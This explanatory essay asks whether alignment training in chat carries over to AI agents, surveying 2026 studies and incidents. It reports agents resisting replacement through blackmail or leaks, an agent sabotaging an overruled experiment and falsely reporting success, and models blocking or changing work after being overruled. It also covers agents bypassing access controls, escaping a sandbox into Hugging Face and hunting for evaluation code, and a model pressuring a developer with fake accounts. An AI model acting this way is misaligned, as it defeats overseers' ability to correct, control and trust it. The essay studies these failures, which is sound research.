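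This is encouraging for a developer who can't build a working copy of every customer's software, since adding a list of tools to an existing chat takes little work. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement. The model also got no practice at using tools well, or at deciding, forty steps into a job, whether an old approval covers a new action.

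### Removing the symptom

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can reduce misbehaviour on the test without preventing it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which didn't receive that training.

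Those models also had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test-like data. In the controlled experiments, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment than models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like scenarios.

Once a developer has trained a model on blackmail scenarios, a near-zero blackmail rate can therefore mean that the model has better values or only that it has learned what to do when an email mentions an affair, and the developer can't tell which from the test. The developer loses a warning sign and may gain little safety in other situations. Chen and colleagues' automated research agents had a similar problem when they worked towards only one test.

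Direct training still makes sense for narrow faults. Kutasov and colleagues recommend it for problems such as a model's weakness to one particular trick. The wholesaler could reasonably want to train the agent on the exact case of a customer who has already paid. But the developer would be wrong to treat that fix as proof that the agent will also respect employees' private records.

### Teaching the reasons first

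Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on open models by training them, before fine-tuning, on documents about how they should behave and why. They then gave two models the same fine-tuning, which expressed only preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper art and transport, while the one trained on pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on politics.

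In the serious test, the model worked as a company's email agent and found out that the company might replace it. It could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges in chat, with no tools or long files.

| Model | Misconduct before | After chats with written reasoning | After documents and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
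| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Without the documents, the developer would need 10 to 60 times as much chat data to match the combined method, depending on the model and on whether the chats include reasoning. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With enough chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also came close to zero without the documents, so documents seem most useful when example chats are scarce, as they usually are for a new kind of request.

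The result is stronger evidence of transfer between forms than between topics. Li and colleagues' documents discussed why an AI shouldn't go to extremes to preserve itself, and the agent test checked for exactly that behaviour. The result doesn't show that the same model would be any better at handling a supplier's invoice with new bank details.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In all these tests, nobody asked the model to misbehave. Another way to look for a gap between chat and agent behaviour is to check whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it when it has the tools to carry it out. If someone in the wholesaler's warehouse asks for a colleague's medical notes, a chat assistant can't open them, but an agent connected to the personnel files can.

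Doubts about whether behaviour trained in chat carries over to agents go back to 2024. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues found a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had reworded the requests for the agent, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

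Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Fixed rules in code, rather than another AI model, determined whether a tool call was forbidden. Some system prompts told the model to check that each action was authorized. Even with these prompts, all six models sometimes refused in their final answer after attempting a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 that combined such a prompt with an improper request.

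In some of these cases, the model may have identified the request as improper only after making a forbidden call. For example, an agent could open patients' records and then decline to pass anything on. That is better than handing the records over, but the agent has still opened files it shouldn't have. The 219 cases also exclude runs in which the model made a forbidden call and never refused, so they don't measure the total rate of misconduct.

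Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question of training coverage in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and in versions with tools. Among the requests each model had refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call in the matching version with tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
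|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. A developer who ranked models by their refusals in chat would miss this difference. Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

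The agent versions of the requests also named particular tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools. Cartagena and Teixeira partly dealt with this by leaving the tools' names out of half their requests. Gupta and colleagues also tested models that are older and much smaller than the best commercial ones, so the rates they measured are a poor guide to current products.

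Their results suggest that a business can narrow the gap by adding safety instructions to the system prompt. With those instructions, Gemma's rate fell from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that differed between harmful and harmless requests and was usually weaker when tools were present. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. It mostly did so by stopping the model from using any tool rather than by getting it to make a safe call, and an agent that doesn't use its tools isn't very useful.

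*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) offers a little evidence for each side. In its tests of open models, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. In a small pilot, the researchers then trained models on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 harmless exchanges. Three combinations of model and training method made fewer harmful calls afterwards without losing the harmless behaviour the researchers tested. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, also made fewer harmful calls but became less willing to use the tool for harmless requests. The researchers ran each training setup only once, so the results show that refusals in text can carry over to tool calls, but give little indication of how often they do.

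### Broad principles or wider coverage

Developers can respond by teaching a model better reasons for its conduct or by training it on more of the situations it will meet.

The case for teaching an agent principles is that nobody can list every situation it will face. An agent that understands why it shouldn't use an employee's private life as leverage can apply the same reasoning to a supplier's. The advice chats and the stories are good evidence for this, because training on them improved conduct in tests that barely resembled them.

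Explaining the reasons for rules may also make models less likely to reinterpret them to justify harm. Li and colleagues compared three training documents built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety policy to justify harm in 20% of cases after training on the rules alone, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

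Supporters of wider coverage can reply that a model may learn a principle and still not act on it. Gupta and colleagues' models recognized harmful requests well enough to refuse them in chat. Subrules also reduced misconduct in Li and colleagues' agent tests, so explanations aren't the only thing that helps. Developers can also check specific conduct far more easily than understanding, for example by counting how often an agent opens the payroll folder when its task is to send reminders.

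Coverage matters most when other training reinforces bad behaviour. If an environment rewards an agent for deleting a failing test, a story about an honest AI may not prevent the habit. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. The remedy in those environments is to change the scoring so that it doesn't reward cheating.

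The two approaches seem to work better together. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the gains from documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and adding reinforcement learning produced a better final model. They found that the improvements from documents, high-quality chats and varied environments added to one another. Li and colleagues got better results from combining documents and chats than from using either alone.

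That second result is easy to over-read, because Li and colleagues combined principles with chats that demonstrated conduct but contained no agent work. Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing principles together with coverage of agents when they included unused tools, but the effect was small. None of these studies compared adding another thousand realistic agent environments with adding another set of documents at equal cost.

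It seems that teaching principles is the easier first step when a model doesn't know how to act in a new setting, while training in specific environments is necessary where skill training rewards bad conduct. People also delegate more of the same task to a coding agent than to a chat assistant, so even a familiar topic can require training examples of new choices.

### New scenarios after the old ones stopped working

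Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original misconduct tests. Kutasov and colleagues are careful to say that the score applies only to those tests. A more optimistic reading is that the company found the gap and largely closed it.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that the earlier tests would have missed. In one simulated AI laboratory, an agent had objected on welfare grounds to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the project leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it disabled the part of the experiment it objected to and reported that the whole experiment had run successfully.

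Claude Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score on the older tests, blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both models told the team, and no Claude model interfered secretly. Open interference is far better than sabotage, but the agent would still be overriding a company's final decision.

It also suggests that relying on principles carries a risk, because a model that takes ethics seriously may trust its own judgement too much. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot also interfered openly, so the results don't show that Anthropic's training caused this. The newer Opus 4.7 did so in only two of its 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in five of 20, but that is too few runs to establish a trend.

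In another scenario, a company founder named Marcus was hiding from investors a payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent out the misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board's minutes. In another, it warned the investors without Marcus's knowledge after he had told it to stop. Training a model only to refuse more, or only to obey more, would fix one of these failures and worsen the other.

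Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, so their failure rates are little evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. Finding no failures in a model doesn't prove it safe either, because zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs. It hid its interference slightly more often in those runs than in the others, so suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better. But it could do so in many other tests, and a falling rate of misconduct would then partly reflect how well models recognize tests.

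This dispute has arisen over a real case, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The answer matters for estimating *m*(uncovered), because only better training would help on a customer's live system.

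### Developers grading their own work

Anthropic designed the training in *Teaching Claude Why*, wrote most of the tests and used Claude to produce the data. This is a limited problem for the main comparisons, since every version of the model took the same tests. It matters more for absolute claims of safety, because Anthropic also chose which failures to look for. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results with the same methods.

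Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from unknown "context-dependent misalignment" is low. The term covers models that behave well in many settings and badly in others, which would be the worry if alignment training failed to carry over. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

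*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

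The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that alignment training carries over to agents, since a model that behaves badly in unfamiliar settings but can't do much damage wouldn't have caused one either. METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, though it removed none and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

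### What the 2026 incidents can show

Agents also misbehaved outside simulations in 2026. On 16 September, OpenAI began voluntarily publishing such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, starting with six reports. By mid-October there were 19 reports, most of them about incidents from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had often discovered the incidents months after they happened.

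In one case, an agent researching public data got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. These cases show that good conduct in chat doesn't reliably prevent an agent from exceeding its authority.

Gaps in training coverage may not fully explain this behaviour. In the models' notes, the agent on the government website repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, and the one with the wallet questioned whether it had permission, but both carried on. They seem to have recognized the relevant rule and argued themselves out of following it, so the problem wasn't simply that they hadn't been taught it. Training might still have lacked examples of stopping at that point.

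The most serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company identifies several causes that would have mattered even with much wider alignment data:

- Training had reinforced cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.
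- The agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.
- Agents that were supposed to work alone learned to communicate. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.
- The evaluation ran without safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. In a later test, the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

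The third cause is especially hard to explain by training coverage alone, because the habit carried over very well to the second setting but was wrong for it. More training in cooperation, by itself, could have made this worse.

Automated grading may have contributed to other incidents too. Forlini reports that the grader in the hospital data case didn't consistently flag the agent's conduct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it reinforces the cheating. Expanding the training data under the same faulty grader would appear to cover more situations while rewarding misconduct.

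OpenAI's remedies nevertheless include broader training coverage. The company is building environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. It is also expanding graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken. This suggests that OpenAI regards missing training as part of the problem, but the new training could help even if missing training was not the main cause.

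*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) points to another cause, which is incorrect information about the agent's environment. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A more careful agent might have noticed, but it would have had to disbelieve its instructions.

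Lists of incidents also can't provide a rate without a count of the opportunities for misconduct. Nineteen cases could come from 20,000 similar opportunities or 20 million. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as its four, but most of those transcripts may come from runs without internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate. Developers find some kinds of misconduct more easily than others, and OpenAI chooses what to publish under its own framework.

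Many of these agents were working on developers' training and evaluation tasks, often without the usual safeguards, so their failures don't show that customers had started asking for things the alignment data didn't cover.

To test that explanation, a developer could take two copies of the same early model and train them identically, except that one also practises respecting permissions in agent tasks. The developer would then give both copies the same tools, instructions and safeguards and test them on new tasks, some similar to the extra practice and some very different. If the extra practice reduced misconduct only on the similar tasks, missing coverage would be a good explanation for failures on those tasks. If a few documents about permissions worked just as well on both kinds of task, the developer could spend less effort training for each new kind of request.
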